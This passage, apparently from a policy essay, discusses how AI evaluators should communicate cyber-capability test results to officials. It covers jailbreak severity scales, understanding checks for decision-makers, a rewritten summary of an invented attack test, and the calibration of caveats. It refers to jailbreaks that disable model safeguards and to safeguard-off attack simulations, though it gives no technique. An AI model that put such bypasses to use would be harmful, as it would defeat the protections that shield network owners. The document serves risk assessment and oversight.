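| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
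| Breadth of capability gain | It works on a single vulnerability | It works for many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one before. If "several" means five, CJS-4 is 125 times as serious as CJS-1, but an official who sees only the numbers might assume it is four times as serious.

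Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have given attackers a new capability and scored accordingly. A jailbreak that does the same today scores zero for capability gain because every scanner detects the flaw. That zero ends the scoring, so the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Another of the company's examples, described in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), is at the other extreme. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack gets CJS-4.

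The scale's best feature is that it puts the baseline comparison first, since summaries often leave it out. But it would not have settled the argument over Amazon's bypass. The bypass was CJS-0 if Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same, but it could have been much higher if officials were right to fear that it would also work on harder tasks. The accurate rating on 12 June might have been "somewhere from CJS-0 to CJS-2, depending on a test that nobody has run". A single level can't express that uncertainty, and a little doubt about capability gain can change the result a lot because a zero on that criterion stops the scoring.

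Evaluators can reduce this problem by giving a range of levels, along with the four separate scores, the date, and the scorer's name. The separate scores matter because a powerful jailbreak that is very hard to find can have the same total as a weak one that everyone knows. The draft lets assessors raise a calculated level but never lower it. A company could still keep the level down by choosing a low score for capability gain at the start.

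According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, US federal agencies spent years setting deadlines for fixing software flaws by CVSS, a severity score from 0 to 10. The score didn't show whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether the affected computer was exposed. The government has since replaced that policy with a method that considers such circumstances. A jailbreak likewise matters more in a model that controls important computers than in a customer service chatbot. The newsletter's author is a founding member of a rival scoring project and proposes it as the best place to develop a jailbreak scale, but his criticism of single scores doesn't depend on that.

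In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released a similar framework that scores four components from zero to three. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, two of them are grouped under "likelihood", meaning how easy a jailbreak is to find and use. An official could easily mistake that for the probability of an attack. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. Comments from security experts should improve both scales, but they won't show how ministers interpret a rating such as "CJS-2".

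### Testing the decision-maker

All these methods change what the official reads. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking what the official has understood. The paper starts from the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. People once had to understand a system to write a good safety case for it. Now an AI model can draft a coherent one, so a safety case no longer proves that anyone understands the system.

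Under the proposal, the decision-maker produces a Personal Understanding Statement claiming that she understands enough to make the decision. She has to show that she understands the decision, how it is framed, the system in its setting, and the argument that the system is safe. She must be able to explain each of these, reason about it, predict the effects of a change, challenge it and revise her view. She also lists what she doesn't understand and says whether it matters.

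For the invented finding, an assessor could ask the official to predict what would happen to the success rate if the network had defenders. The assessor could then ask what she would do if the older model had scored 0 of 20, to see whether the comparison affects her decision.

The proposal also has a useful test for simplifications, which it calls "felicitous falsehoods". They are acceptable if they are true enough for the decision at hand. For example, "The model can attack networks" is true enough for deciding whether to fund another test, but not whether to ban the model.

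Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company's choice about whether to use an AI coding agent, and on a book's argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They were able to write the statements and devise the tests, and found that doing so improved the safety argument. But they did not give the tests to any decision-makers, so nobody knows whether busy officials would take them, whether an aide could coach someone to pass, or whether people who pass make better decisions.

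### The invented finding, rewritten

Here is a version of the invented finding for a minister, using the methods with the best support.

> With its safeguards off and nobody defending the network, a new AI model completed a simulated attack in 4 of 20 runs, compared with 3 of 20 for an older model already on sale. The new model's true success rate under these conditions could be anywhere from 6% to 44%, a range that reflects the small number of runs, not differences between strong and weak networks. The test gives no evidence that the new model is better at this attack than the older one, but it is too small to show that they are equal. With its safeguards on, the new model completed no attacks in 60 runs, so its true rate for ordinary requests is probably below 5%. The test does not show how hard it is to get past the safeguards, or how the model would perform against a defended network.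 We think there is a remote chance (1% to 5%) that the released model will let an unskilled user break into a defended company this year, but our confidence in this is low because nobody has tested the model against defenders. In a worst case, which is for planning only and not a forecast, someone gets past the safeguards, finds a hospital network that nobody monitors at night, and makes ten attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds would then be between about 45% and nearly 100%, but we have not estimated how likely the earlier steps are. We would change our view if the new model could break into a defended network and the older one could not, which we can test in two weeks.

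The first sentence is long, but it includes the test conditions and the older model's success, the facts most likely to reverse the decision.

Writing a number also makes the evaluators decide what they mean. Their original judgement said only "unlikely", which means 25% to 35% on the British yardstick. If they meant 1% to 5%, they had chosen the wrong word and might never have noticed the mistake.

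The worst case now has a range as well, because the earlier figure of 89% treated the 20% success rate as exact.

No one has tested this text on officials, and the evidence for its parts varies.

| Part of the rewrite | Evidence about readers |
|---|---|
| Conditions in the first sentence | Journalists in the press-release trial kept cautious main claims more often than separate caveats |
| Number beside the probability phrase | Several experiments, mostly on the public |
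| "4 of 20 runs" | One experiment on online workers, who responded more to sample sizes than to intervals |
| Confidence in its own sentence | A rule in ICD 203, which the experiment on its scale did not test |
| Worst case marked as not a forecast | Discouraging, since many headlines in 2009 were alarming despite the label "reasonable worst case" |
| What would change the evaluators' view | Recommended by ICD 203 and STREAM |

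Better wording also can't make up for a missing test. Schwartz and Waters argue that dashboards and training help people interpret AI scores but don't show how a system behaves in ordinary use. The rewrite has the same problem, since readers can learn from it only that the evaluators don't know what would happen on defended networks.

### A ten-minute check

Before sending the summary, the evaluators can try it on someone similar to its intended reader, such as a civil servant from another department. A colleague from the same laboratory is unsuitable because she will fill in missing conditions from memory. The trial reader reads the summary for a few minutes, puts it away, and then explains in her own words what the test found and what she would do about it.

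The evaluators should write down beforehand what a correct answer must include. Here, it needs the missing defenders, the switched-off safeguards and the older model. Some wrong answers show which part to repair:

- "The model can break into one company in five" means that the reader has lost the test conditions.
- "It's no more dangerous than the old one" means that she has taken a lack of evidence for proof that the two are equal.
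- "I'd hold it back, because a hospital attack would probably work" suggests that she has read the worst case as a forecast.

A reader who restates the finding correctly passes the check even if she would still block the model, since she may have a low threshold for blocking or other aims. The evaluators should ask her why.

Testing a summary on five officials will usually catch a common misreading. If 40% of officials would misread it, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the five will. But five correct answers don't prove that misreading is rare, since they are compatible with a rate as high as 45%. Two minutes of training made officials less overconfident about their own guesses, so a check this short may also be worth the time. Nobody seems to have tested such a check on AI findings.

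### Long caveats and safe ones

A minister may read only the first sentence. The rewrite fits on one page, but even that can be too long, and in the Danish experiments politicians relied more on their existing attitudes when given more evidence. Evaluators therefore have to rank caveats by whether they could reverse the decision, alone or in combination, and keep the rest for the technical report. The ranking depends on the official's options, so evaluators need to ask her what she plans to do. The older model matters a lot if she is considering delaying the new one, but much less if she is deciding whether to fund hospital network defences.

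Hedging can also protect the author and leave the reader poorly informed. An evaluator who writes "we cannot rule out an attack" will never be wrong, whether or not an attack happens, so an official learns very little from the sentence. "No successes in 60 runs, which excludes rates above about 5% for ordinary requests" is also cautious, but a later test could show that it was wrong.

Institutes can discourage defensive hedging by checking evaluators' forecasts against what happens. If evaluators give each of 100 events a 1% to 5% chance, between one and five should happen. If 15 happen, the evaluators have been far too reassuring. Researchers had enough forecasts from the Canadian intelligence unit to show that it was underconfident, but an AI institute makes far fewer judgements and might need years to build such a record. Until then, officials can ask about each caveat what the evaluators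 would have written if the test had come out the other way. If they would have written the same sentence, the caveat gives no information about this model.
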